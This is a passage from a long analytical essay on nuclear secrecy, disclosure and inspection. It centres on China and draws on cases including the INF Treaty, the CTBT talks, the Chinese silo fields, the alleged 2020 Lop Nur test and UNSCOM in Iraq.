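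The Cold War talks on the INF Treaty are a better test because the same two countries first failed to reach a deal and then succeeded. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one factory, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing details of other missiles. Inspectors might miss some violations, but the risk to secrets fell sharply, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

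Soviet leaders also came to think they had less to lose from inspection, because they decided that their military opposed it more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Leaders can therefore sincerely object to inspection on security grounds while relying on generals who have other reasons to oppose it.

The third set is Iraq from 1990 to 2003, where the government obstructed inspectors partly because it feared they would help its enemies overthrow it.

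Coe and Vaynman calculate that arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of military spending in the past two centuries. The documents show that governments often worried about what inspectors would see, but they don't show how many treaties would have succeeded without that worry. Political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leaders, can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*.

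### Showing a weapon without giving it away

Governments sometimes reveal a weapon to frighten a rival, with no treaty involved. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Green and Austin Long ask when it is worth the risk to reveal weapons and sensors that may stop working once the opponent knows about them. Long says in a 2021 International Security podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, that the answer depends mostly on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily the opponent can fix the weakness that the weapon exploits.

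In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it expected the Soviets to find a fix if they knew, and it had no good substitute for the warning that tracking gave. After John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed the capability, the Soviet Union moved its submarines closer to home. By the 1980s American officials believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever the Soviets learned, so they began to discuss their tracking ability in public, hoping to persuade Moscow that it could not compete. Long thinks this worked fairly well, though the evidence is mostly American.

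By this test, a small nuclear force should keep its hiding places secret, because it has few substitutes for them and an opponent can respond to a disclosed location just by aiming at it. The test also gives some support to the Chinese view that only the strong can use transparency to strengthen deterrence, since a country with many weapons is hurt less by losing the use of one.

A weak country can gain from disclosure if its opponent cannot quickly counter what it reveals. It may also be able to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how, in the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false details. In *Article Review 145* (2020), a review of Green and Long's longer study, James Holmes of the US Naval War College suggests that a government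 could show that a missile can hit ships at a given distance while keeping the technical data secret. China's military parades can serve a similar purpose.

### What secrecy costs

Wu thinks that in the 1970s each side's overestimate of the other helped keep the peace by making both hold back. But overestimates can also lead planners to build more weapons. Wu's 2013 article disputes claims by an American professor and a Russian general that China had thousands of warheads. By Wu's calculation, China's estimated plutonium and enriched uranium would make 450 to 640 warheads, or roughly 200 to 300 in service if it kept a large reserve of material. People who believed in thousands of hidden warheads would probably have doubted even a published total, since nobody could check it.

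*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) reports that American strategists are debating whether deterring Russia and China together requires a larger arsenal. Some want to deploy more warheads against China's new silos. Secrecy is only part of the reason, since the buildup is real and visible. The harm to China could still be large. In the launcher example, aiming two warheads at each target instead of one raises the chance of destroying all 20 located launchers from 12 to 82 percent, while hidden launchers are unaffected. A country that hides its plans but cannot hide its launchers may therefore alarm its opponent into building more weapons without protecting its own.

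Hidden strength cannot deter an attack, as the Russo-Japanese case shows, so a country whose force would survive one has a reason to say so.

The case for secrecy is strongest when:

- the force is small enough that a list of targets could leave almost nothing after an attack and missile defenses
- the opponent does not already have that information
- the opponent could act on it before the launchers moved
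- the weaker side cannot rule out an attack

The case for openness is strongest when enough weapons would survive an attack anyway, or when the information would not help an opponent aim a warhead. Budgets and doctrine usually don't help with aiming, and neither do totals unless the opponent has found nearly every launcher. The same country can therefore have good reasons to publish its total and to hide its garrisons.

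Disclosure may be becoming less harmful to China. Its 2025 arms control white paper, as printed in China Daily, describes improvements in early warning, rapid response and survivability. Wu now argues that China should put more weight on reassuring others, but he expects Chinese strategists to agree only once they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He says Washington could help by showing restraint in its own offensive and defensive forces.

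China's 320 new missile silos show why they may not believe it yet. Wu takes that number from public assessments. With the odds in the example and two warheads per silo, about three silos would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be about 4 percent. The attack would use 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. If China fired its missiles on warning, many could leave before the warheads arrived. Commercial satellites photographed the silos during construction, so declaring their locations would now reveal little, but declaring how many hold missiles would reveal more.

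## What does disclosure add when satellites and sensors already see so much?

China's opponent already watches it with satellites, seismic stations and signals intercepts, so any Chinese declaration would give away information only to the extent that it changed what that opponent believes. That change can be close to nothing for one kind of weapon and large for another in the same arsenal.

### Two estimates

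Suppose a country has 100 missile silos and 40 mobile launchers. Silos take months to dig in the open, so satellites can count them, and the opponent estimates that there are 95 to 105. The launchers spend most of their time in garages and tunnels, so the opponent's estimate for them is much wider, from 20 to 100. Its cautious planners set aside two warheads for every weapon that might exist. The country then declares both totals, and the opponent believes it.

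| | Estimate before | Declared total | Warheads set aside before | Warheads set aside after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 95 to 105 | 100 | 210 | 200 |
| Mobile launchers | 20 to 100 | 40 | 200 | 80 |

Declaring the silos frees 10 of the opponent's warheads for other uses. Declaring the launchers frees 120, although it doesn't reveal where any launcher is. If the country had 95 launchers instead of 40, an honest declaration would free only 10 warheads. A wide estimate therefore protects a country most when the true number is near the low end.

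The example assumes that the opponent believes both numbers. The opponent could check the silo total against its own photographs, but it would need inspectors to check the launcher total. Inspection adds the most information where satellite coverage is weakest, which is also where a small force hides the weapons it expects to survive an attack.

Unequal sensors don't always favor secrecy, though. If two countries exchange the same kinds of data, the one with poorer satellites learns more. On that ground alone, a country with weak national technical means should welcome an exchange. China had a different complaint in the 1990s, that a treaty could let the leading power use its own sensors as a legal instrument against countries that lacked them.

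### The test ban talks

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), negotiated in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It created an international network of seismic, underwater, low-frequency sound and radioactivity sensors. According to the CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organization in Vienna, 307 of 337 planned facilities were operating by February 2026. Every member can have the data, so a country with no spy satellites gets the same readings as the United States. The ban itself drew a separate complaint, recorded in 1993 notes on the Federation of American Scientists website, that it would freeze American and Russian superiority.

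The dispute was over what else could count as evidence. The United States wanted governments to be allowed to request an on-site inspection based on their own satellites and intercepts. China wanted requests to be based on the shared network. It argued that only a few countries had advanced national technical means, that others couldn't check what those countries claimed to have seen, and that giving such means a formal role would invite abuse and license spying. In 1996 China's reconnaissance satellites still dropped their film to earth in capsules. China also proposed adding satellites to the shared network so that all members could use them, but other governments thought this too expensive.

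The two countries also disagreed about how inspections should be approved. Washington at first wanted them to go ahead unless the treaty's 51-member Executive Council voted to stop them, while Beijing wanted to require a two-thirds vote in favor. In *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998), the Chinese arms control specialist Zou Yunhua writes that China held out on two issues late in the talks, the possible abuse of on-site inspections and the requirement that every state able to test join before the treaty could take effect. In June 1996, as the June 28 deadline approached, the Canadian ambassador moderating the inspection talks told the Conference on Disarmament that he was increasingly concerned about how far apart the delegations were.

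| Question | China | United States | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can support a request? | Data from the shared network | Also national technical means | Either, or both together |
| How does the council decide? | 34 of 51 must approve | Inspection proceeds unless the council stops it | 30 of 51 must approve, within 96 hours |

China lost on national technical means, although the treaty requires governments to gather such information in line with international law, including respect for sovereignty. On voting, it got roughly half of what it wanted. Its proposal would have let 18 council members block an inspection by opposing it or abstaining, while the final text requires 22. The host country may also shield sensitive places unrelated to testing, and the council can penalize a government that makes frivolous or abusive requests.

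The voting rule makes it harder for the stronger side to use its advantage. A government that wants an inspection based on what its satellites detected has to persuade 30 others, and it may have to show them evidence that reveals how good its satellites are. This answers much of the Chinese objection. Zou reports that China was not entirely satisfied but thought the text was balanced in general and the best it could get. The American delegate told the Conference on Disarmament much the same, describing the choice as one between this treaty and no treaty.

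Two years later, American and Chinese specialists were rehearsing on-site inspections together, as Filarowski (1998) describes in *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*. But nobody has carried out a real inspection under the treaty, because it cannot take effect until nine more states, including China and the United States, ratify it.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a weaker side losing its secrecy to satellites. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. That August, an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined.

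In June 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, without any Soviet disclosure, it lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25, using more satellite film and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. The true number was probably about four. A Soviet declaration would have added a great deal to what Washington knew in 1960, but little by the end of 1961.

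The two countries were in a crisis over Berlin at the time. That same September a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, drafted a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces, in case the crisis led to war. Kennedy asked his generals about a first strike but did not order one. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The following spring Khrushchev decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and historians generally think the exposed weakness of his long-range force was one of his reasons.

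This is fair evidence that being seen as weak is dangerous for a weaker power, since the stronger side did consider attacking more seriously. But the bluff also hurt the Soviet Union before it failed, because Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programs in early 1961, while the missile gap still seemed possible. An honest Soviet missile count in 1959 would have removed one argument for those programs, though it would also have shown Washington the Soviet weakness two years sooner.

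Satellite photographs could show a launch pad but not whether its crew was ready, and they couldn't rule out hidden weapons. In Cuba, American aircraft photographed the missile sites, but analysts never confirmed where the warheads were and underestimated the number of Soviet troops by tens of thousands. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned only in 1992 that those troops had had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, so keeping the weapons secret had not helped deter one.

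### The silo fields

Sixty years after Corona satellites photographed Soviet missile sites, private researchers found new Chinese missile silos in satellite images that anyone could buy. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute reported about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. Within two months other researchers had found silo fields in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Builders had covered the holes with inflatable domes, but the domes helped give the silos away because they stood in a regular grid and resembled ones at a known missile training site. Zhao wrote at the time that how experts on each side interpreted the buildup could reshape the security relationship.

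The discovery of China's silos taught the US government little. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said the public was finding out what the command had been saying all along. The researchers mostly informed the public, allied governments and Congress, and they could do so partly because China had said nothing. China lost both its secrecy about the silos and the chance to explain them first.

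China still benefited from hiding how many silos held missiles and which ones. Suppose 100 of the 320 are loaded and an attacker has 200 warheads, each with the 90 percent chance of success used earlier. If the attacker knows which silos are loaded, it can aim two warheads at each, and on average one missile survives. If it doesn't know, the best it can do is aim one warhead at each of 200 silos. Some of those silos will be empty, and about 44 missiles will survive. To reduce that to one, the attacker would have to aim two warheads at every silo, which would take 640 warheads.

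Publishing the total of 100 would leave most of this protection in place because the attacker still wouldn't know which silos to aim at, but a list of the loaded silos would destroy it. Letting an inspector open chosen silos would remove part of it, unless China could move the missiles afterward.

American planners once devised a way to disclose how many missiles they had without revealing where they were. In 1979 the Carter administration proposed shuttling 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Crews would have opened ports in the shelter roofs from time to time so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles, then shuffled them again. President Reagan canceled the plan in 1981, so nobody knows how well it would have worked, but it shows that the stronger side also took the risk of revealing missile locations seriously when it feared for its own silos.

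### Did China test in 2020?

Sensors can also leave both sides unable to settle a dispute. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020 and preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the test ban. He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

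Later that month Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event at magnitude 2.75. In remarks the Star Tribune carried, he called it a probable explosion, based on a comparison with past explosions and earthquakes.

Seismic monitoring did not establish whether a test had taken place. On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO said its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. On February 17 it added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that, so the CTBTO said it couldn't determine their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the region that was consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar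 when the observations come from a single good station.

Satellite images added little evidence about whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020 and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and a test could have taken place elsewhere on it or left no trace on the surface.

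The size of the alleged explosion depends on the cavity. American officials have since described it as a 10-ton blast. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, but that a factor of 20 to 40 was more likely in hard rock. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock. If 10 tons is what the signal looked like from a distance, the real yield could have been 200 to 400 tons, which would fit DiNanno's description. Without a cavity, 10 tons would be useful mainly for safety tests and simple designs. (Rodgers and Bermudez think the local geology suits decoupling because the site lies in a salt lake, which is hard to square with tests in granite.)

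China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Li relied on the first CTBTO statement, since the second had not yet come out. But the CTBTO's network can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, so it would probably have reported nothing conclusive whether or not China had set off a muffled 10-ton one. Li's suspicion about Washington's motives was better supported, because President Trump had already announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others.

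Washington has kept back evidence too, if it has any. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw declined to say whether the accusation rested on more than seismic readings. China worried in 1996 about this situation, in which a strong state makes a charge and others can't examine the basis for it. The treaty would require Washington to get the support of 30 governments before inspectors could go to Lop Nur, but it is not in force, so Washington can accuse China without persuading anyone.

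### What would more access reveal?

Seismic stations closer to Lop Nur would make small explosions easier to identify. Yeaw says China refused to allow stations as close to its site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports another US complaint, that China at one time blocked the CTBTO's access to data from Chinese stations. According to the CTBTO, however, its head, Robert Floyd, spoke of a growing partnership after visiting several of those stations on his first official trip to China.

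The risk of exposing its retaliatory missiles gives China little reason to refuse seismic stations near its Lop Nur test site. A country doesn't keep those missiles at a test site, and a seismometer can't find a mobile launcher. China may want to protect information about its weapon designs or hide tests, or it may dislike having foreign equipment near a military site. A large country could have any of these motives as easily as a small one.

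Visits can make sensor data more useful. After the United States and China opened relations, the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what they learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels was later useful to the United States. Seismologists need to know the rock and the depth to estimate yield from a tremor, so a visitor's notes can make every later reading more informative. Good sensors therefore don't always make disclosure less valuable, even though a photograph of a silo makes a declaration of that silo redundant.

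Chinese and American officials have nonetheless discussed reciprocal visits to test sites, according to an October 2026 CNN report cited in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN also reported that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal. That month, Daryl Kimball, the association's director, argued in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) for voluntary measures at the old test sites until the treaty takes effect.

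Some visits reveal nothing new. In March 2026, China took envoys from nearly 20 countries to "816", a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing, according to *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Tourists have been walking through the plant's tunnels since 2010.

The United States, meanwhile, is trying to rely less on cooperation from other countries. The Straits Times (2026) reports that the US government set off conventional explosives underground on September 30, 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts. The better such methods work, the less China can hide by refusing access.

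### What Beijing can already read

Chinese officials could fairly object that if both governments disclosed the same information, Washington would learn more than Beijing. The Pentagon's budget documents list the missiles, bombers and submarines it plans to buy. Congressional hearings and government auditors publicize delays and faults, and reporters find out much of the rest. The locations of American missile silos are public. The United States has also published the size of its total stockpile in most recent years, and the latest figure is 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. If the two governments exchanged totals, Beijing would learn almost nothing, while Washington could resolve its uncertainty about as many as 160 warheads that may or may not be in China's silos.

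The objection is right about the amount of new information, but budgets and totals rarely help an attacker aim. The imbalance is a good reason for China to ask for something other than matching disclosures in return, such as the limits on missile defense that Fu wanted to discuss. American openness can also be interrupted. The first Trump administration stopped publishing the stockpile total, and the Biden administration later resumed it.

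The United States also keeps secret the information that China could use most, which is how reliably American sensors can follow a Chinese mobile launcher. Beijing could use it to work out how much of its force would survive an attack. Neither budget documents nor an ordinary declaration of forces would include it. Washington would lose the capability by describing it, for the reasons Green and Long give about submarine tracking.

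China can now see much more for itself. By the Pentagon's count, China had more than 359 satellites capable of intelligence and surveillance work in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. They can photograph American bases, track ships in the Pacific and watch for activity at the Nevada test site. China used to object to national technical means partly because only a few countries had them, but it now has them too.

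More satellites won't give China an equal view of the forces that matter most in a nuclear war. The United States keeps about half of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines, which satellites can't reliably find under water, while China depends more on launchers that move over land. Even if both countries had identical satellites, the United States could look for more of China's weapons than China could of America's.

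## Has inspection been used against the weaker side?

Iraq is the clearest case of a stronger state apparently using inspectors' findings to plan an attack. The United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in December 1998, after UN inspectors had worked there for more than seven years.

### Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that it did, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear part. Iraq accepted the terms under an implicit threat of renewed war. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, while the United States accepted no inspections in return.

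UNSCOM's inspectors found that the services hiding Iraq's weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein. According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), the inspectors carried commercial scanners into Iraq in 1996 and 1997, recorded the services' coded radio traffic and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. In March 1998 the United States took over with automatic equipment that relayed the traffic to its National Security Agency. The United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy what it considered relevant to weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilize the Iraqi government.

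China had voted to create UNSCOM but couldn't see what the new system collected. Weiner (1999) reported in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access.

UNSCOM had at least approved the radio intercepts. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes a Washington Post investigation, which reported that American technicians also hid antennas in UNSCOM's remote camera system in 1996 without telling UNSCOM. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and both of UNSCOM's chairmen said they hadn't known.

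The evidence that inspection helped the bombers comes mainly from the defense analyst William Arkin, who obtained the target list and consulted almost a dozen officers and analysts. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the military's target folders. Of the 100 targets, 49 were regime sites such as palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks, and only 13 were weapons or missile facilities. The 1998 list included about 20 installations connected with Saddam's protection, compared with two that the United States struck in 1991.

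American officials confirmed the radio intercepts but disputed their purpose. They said the material they had kept was of little value against the Iraqi government, and blamed Iraq for having the same services guard its weapons and its president. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman told reporters that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had gone toward "regime-change activities", a denial that doesn't cover choosing bombing targets. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, found it unclear whether the intercepts had guided the bombing, but noted that bombs hit several of the organizations the inspectors had been studying, as well as the home of the man who ran the concealment effort.

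Arkin's account is probably right about the folders, since General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, insisted on bombing only sites identified with high certainty, and UNSCOM had spent years identifying them. This doesn't mean that inspection caused the attack, which came after Iraq had banned inspections in August and UNSCOM had reported that Iraq was still not cooperating.

China took the abuse seriously. As the bombing of Iraq began in December 1998, China's delegate told the Security Council that UNSCOM's leader had played a "dishonourable role" in the crisis, according to a United Nations (1999) summary. In January 2000 Annan proposed Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, to lead a new inspection team. China's foreign ministry replied, in *Spokesperson on the issue of Iraqi weapons inspection* (2000), that the choice of chairman must not "repeat the mistake of the UNSCOM".

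### Iran

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. Iran similarly accused the IAEA afterward of sharing details of Iran's nuclear research facilities with both attackers, according to Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025).

There is little public evidence for this. Just before the war, Iranian media published letters that supposedly showed the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, colluding with Israel. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in them, and The Jerusalem Post reported that they included publicly available records. Both newspapers are Israeli, so neither is a neutral source. In a letter to Grossi, Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, blamed Israel for the attack and wrote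 that the agency's failure to condemn it could amount to "a kind of consent". This complaint is about the agency's politics, and it would be fair even if no inspector had leaked anything.

Four days before the attack, Grossi accused Iran of breaching confidentiality. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had obtained and studied its confidential documents. Iran complained that the agency's findings had given Israel a pretext. After the attack, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

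A leak might have added details such as the layout of underground halls, but it would not have revealed the main sites, because Iran had already declared Natanz and Fordow. Western intelligence had found Fordow even before Iran declared it. Inspectors also knew less by 2025 than they once had. Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA's credibility* explains that Iran ended snap inspections in February 2021, which left inspectors with routine monitoring and access to declared sites.

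Reducing cooperation with inspectors did not protect Iran either. Its parliament voted in June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, while Iran was negotiating with Washington, according to Dawn's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from nuclear watchdog* (2026).

China's foreign ministry condemned the American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and stressed that the facilities were under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections. The strikes give weaker countries a serious reason to doubt the value of inspection, because they show that accepting inspectors doesn't guarantee safety. This is a different reason from the exposure claim, since the strikes don't show that inspectors helped pick the targets.

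### The Yinhe

In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying two ingredients of poison gas to Iran. American ships and planes tracked it around the Persian Gulf while diplomats looked for a port that would let it dock for a search. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that Saudi officials, working with American experts, led an inspection of the ship's 600 containers at Dammam and found neither chemical. The newspaper's *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China demanded an apology and $13 million. The State Department called the incident "unfortunate".

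An American diplomat recalled in ADST's oral history collection *Spy vs Spy* (2018) that officials thought the intelligence was fairly good but that someone might be setting them up. The CIA also worried that the Chinese would get rid of the evidence if Washington told Beijing what it knew. Some American officials later speculated that the crew had dumped or unloaded the chemicals on the way. The South China Morning Post replied that the US Navy had been watching the ship throughout.

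Chinese writers have good reason to resent the incident, but it doesn't support the exposure claim. The searchers learned what was in some commercial containers, information of no military use. The accusation and the pursuit caused the harm, while the inspection cleared China. The Independent reported that Beijing had offered to let inspectors check the cargo at Dubai, so it seems to have expected to be cleared.

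The case better supports the complaint about accusations based on secret intelligence, a complaint China raised at the test ban talks a few months later. Here the intelligence was wrong, and China had no equivalent way to stop and search an American ship.

### The laboratory exchanges

Americans toured China's nuclear weapons sites as guests of Chinese scientists. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes the visits in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He writes that Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, toured the Lop Nur test site in 1982 and took home pieces of rock so that Los Alamos could study how the ground carried the shock of an explosion. Three of the five Americans who visited in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence. When Chinese weapons officials asked in 1994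 to see the Nevada test site in return, the US Department of Energy refused.

The weaker side therefore gave more than it got on access to test sites. The rocks were useful for estimating the size of Chinese tests but not for finding missile launchers. Chinese hosts could also choose what to show. While they entertained Hecker's delegation at their main weapons laboratory in October 1994, China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge.

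The two governments set up a formal exchange program that year. Officials in Washington limited it to subjects such as securing nuclear materials, export controls and verification technology, and several agencies supervised the American scientists. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials at a Chinese institute.

The program then became caught up in an American spy scandal. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had secret information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. In 1999 a US House committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's allegation that visits under the program helped China identify American scientists from whom it could get secrets.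 Di Capua, who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that the committee had ignored the controls in place from the start. Beijing denied stealing any nuclear secrets.

According to Hecker's summary, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded more carefully that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage. This had probably sped up parts of China's program, but the panel thought China more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised against abandoning scientific contacts. The public record doesn't show that the exchanges were the source of the leak.

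Here the stronger country complained that contact exposed its secrets. The Chinese government responded to the Cox Report by cutting off its weapons scientists' contacts with the American laboratories, though its civilian institutes later resumed work with the laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the weapons exchanges in 2004, the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter saying that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". Hecker's Chinese counterpart explained that the espionage charges had humiliated China's weapons scientists at home, where many people now believed they had copied their bombs.

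The exchanges between American and Chinese weapons scientists ended mainly because of American fears of espionage and Chinese concerns about reputation, and Washington's chief loss was a rare view of China's weapons program. China's weapons scientists began working with Russia's in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, even though Russia also has far more warheads than China. This suggests that Beijing worries less about a partner's strength than about whether the partner is likely to become an enemy.

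### The Soviet Union

For three decades the Soviet Union made the same argument as China, and then it accepted inspectors. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military bases and let each other's planes photograph them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the idea an espionage plot. At the time the United States had roughly ten times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and photographs would have shown how few Soviet bombers could reach the United States. Refusing gained the Soviets little time, because American U-2 planes began flying over their country without permission a year later.

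In the test ban talks, which opened in 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many times a year inspectors could investigate suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. The United States at first wanted about 20 visits and had come down to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three, and said that more would only help spies. In August 1963 the two countries settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from outside its territory, but they went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

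Soviet policy changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, told a 35-nation security conference in Stockholm that Moscow would accept inspections. The agreement signed that September let a government send up to four inspectors if it doubted that another was following the rules on announcing large exercises. They could arrive within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48. The host could not refuse the inspection, but it could close off sensitive places. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

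The rules covered Europe as far east as the Urals but not North America, so American officers could inspect the Soviet heartland, while Soviet officers could inspect American troops only in Europe. American inspectors went to an exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and Moscow stayed in the agreement.

The INF Treaty, signed that December, went much further. It allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

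Moscow gained from the deal despite those numbers, and despite dropping its demands to count British and French weapons and to link the deal to American missile defense. The Soviet missiles were for striking Europe and Asia, while the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. The deal removed that threat and let Soviet inspectors into American bases and a missile plant. Inspections continued until 2001, and there is no public evidence that Washington used them to plan an attack.

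This record counts against the broad claim that inspection always serves the stronger side, but less against China's version of it. By 1986 the Soviet Union had around 40,000 warheads, more than the United States, and it led in the type of missile that the INF Treaty banned. It accepted inspectors only after its force had grown too large for a list of locations to endanger it. The large arsenal made accepting them safer, but Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending and improve relations with the West probably mattered more, since earlier Soviet leaders had also had thousands of warheads and still refused.

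### Which inspections invite abuse?

The cases differ most in whether inspection was mutual, how the inspected state came to accept it, and how much the inspectors could see.

| Case | Direction | Basis | Access | Evidence of military misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–98 | One-sided | Imposed after a war | Anywhere, without notice | Strong |
| Yinhe, 1993 | One-sided | Agreed under pressure | One ship's cargo | None |
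| US–China laboratories, 1982–98 | Mutual but unequal | Agreed | Whatever the host allowed | None, though visitors gathered intelligence |
| Iran, to 2025 | One-sided | Agreed by treaty | Mainly declared nuclear sites | Alleged, not shown |
| Stockholm, 1986 | Mutual | Agreed | Short visits, three a year | None known |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Mutual | Agreed | Listed sites, with yearly quotas | None known |

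Iraq is the only strong case of misuse in the table, and it combined one-sided inspection, imposed terms and broad access, so the table can't separate their effects. The details of the case are more informative, because control of the data changed partway through. Scott Ritter, the American who led UNSCOM's work against concealment, told Lynch that his team would "dump" anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety. After the United States took over the equipment in 1998, it decided what to keep. Even under UN control, though, the data had never been secure. Foreign governments were already decoding the tapes, and the hidden antennas dated from 1996. Inspectors had signed pledges never to reveal their findings to their own governments, but information evidently still reached American targeters.

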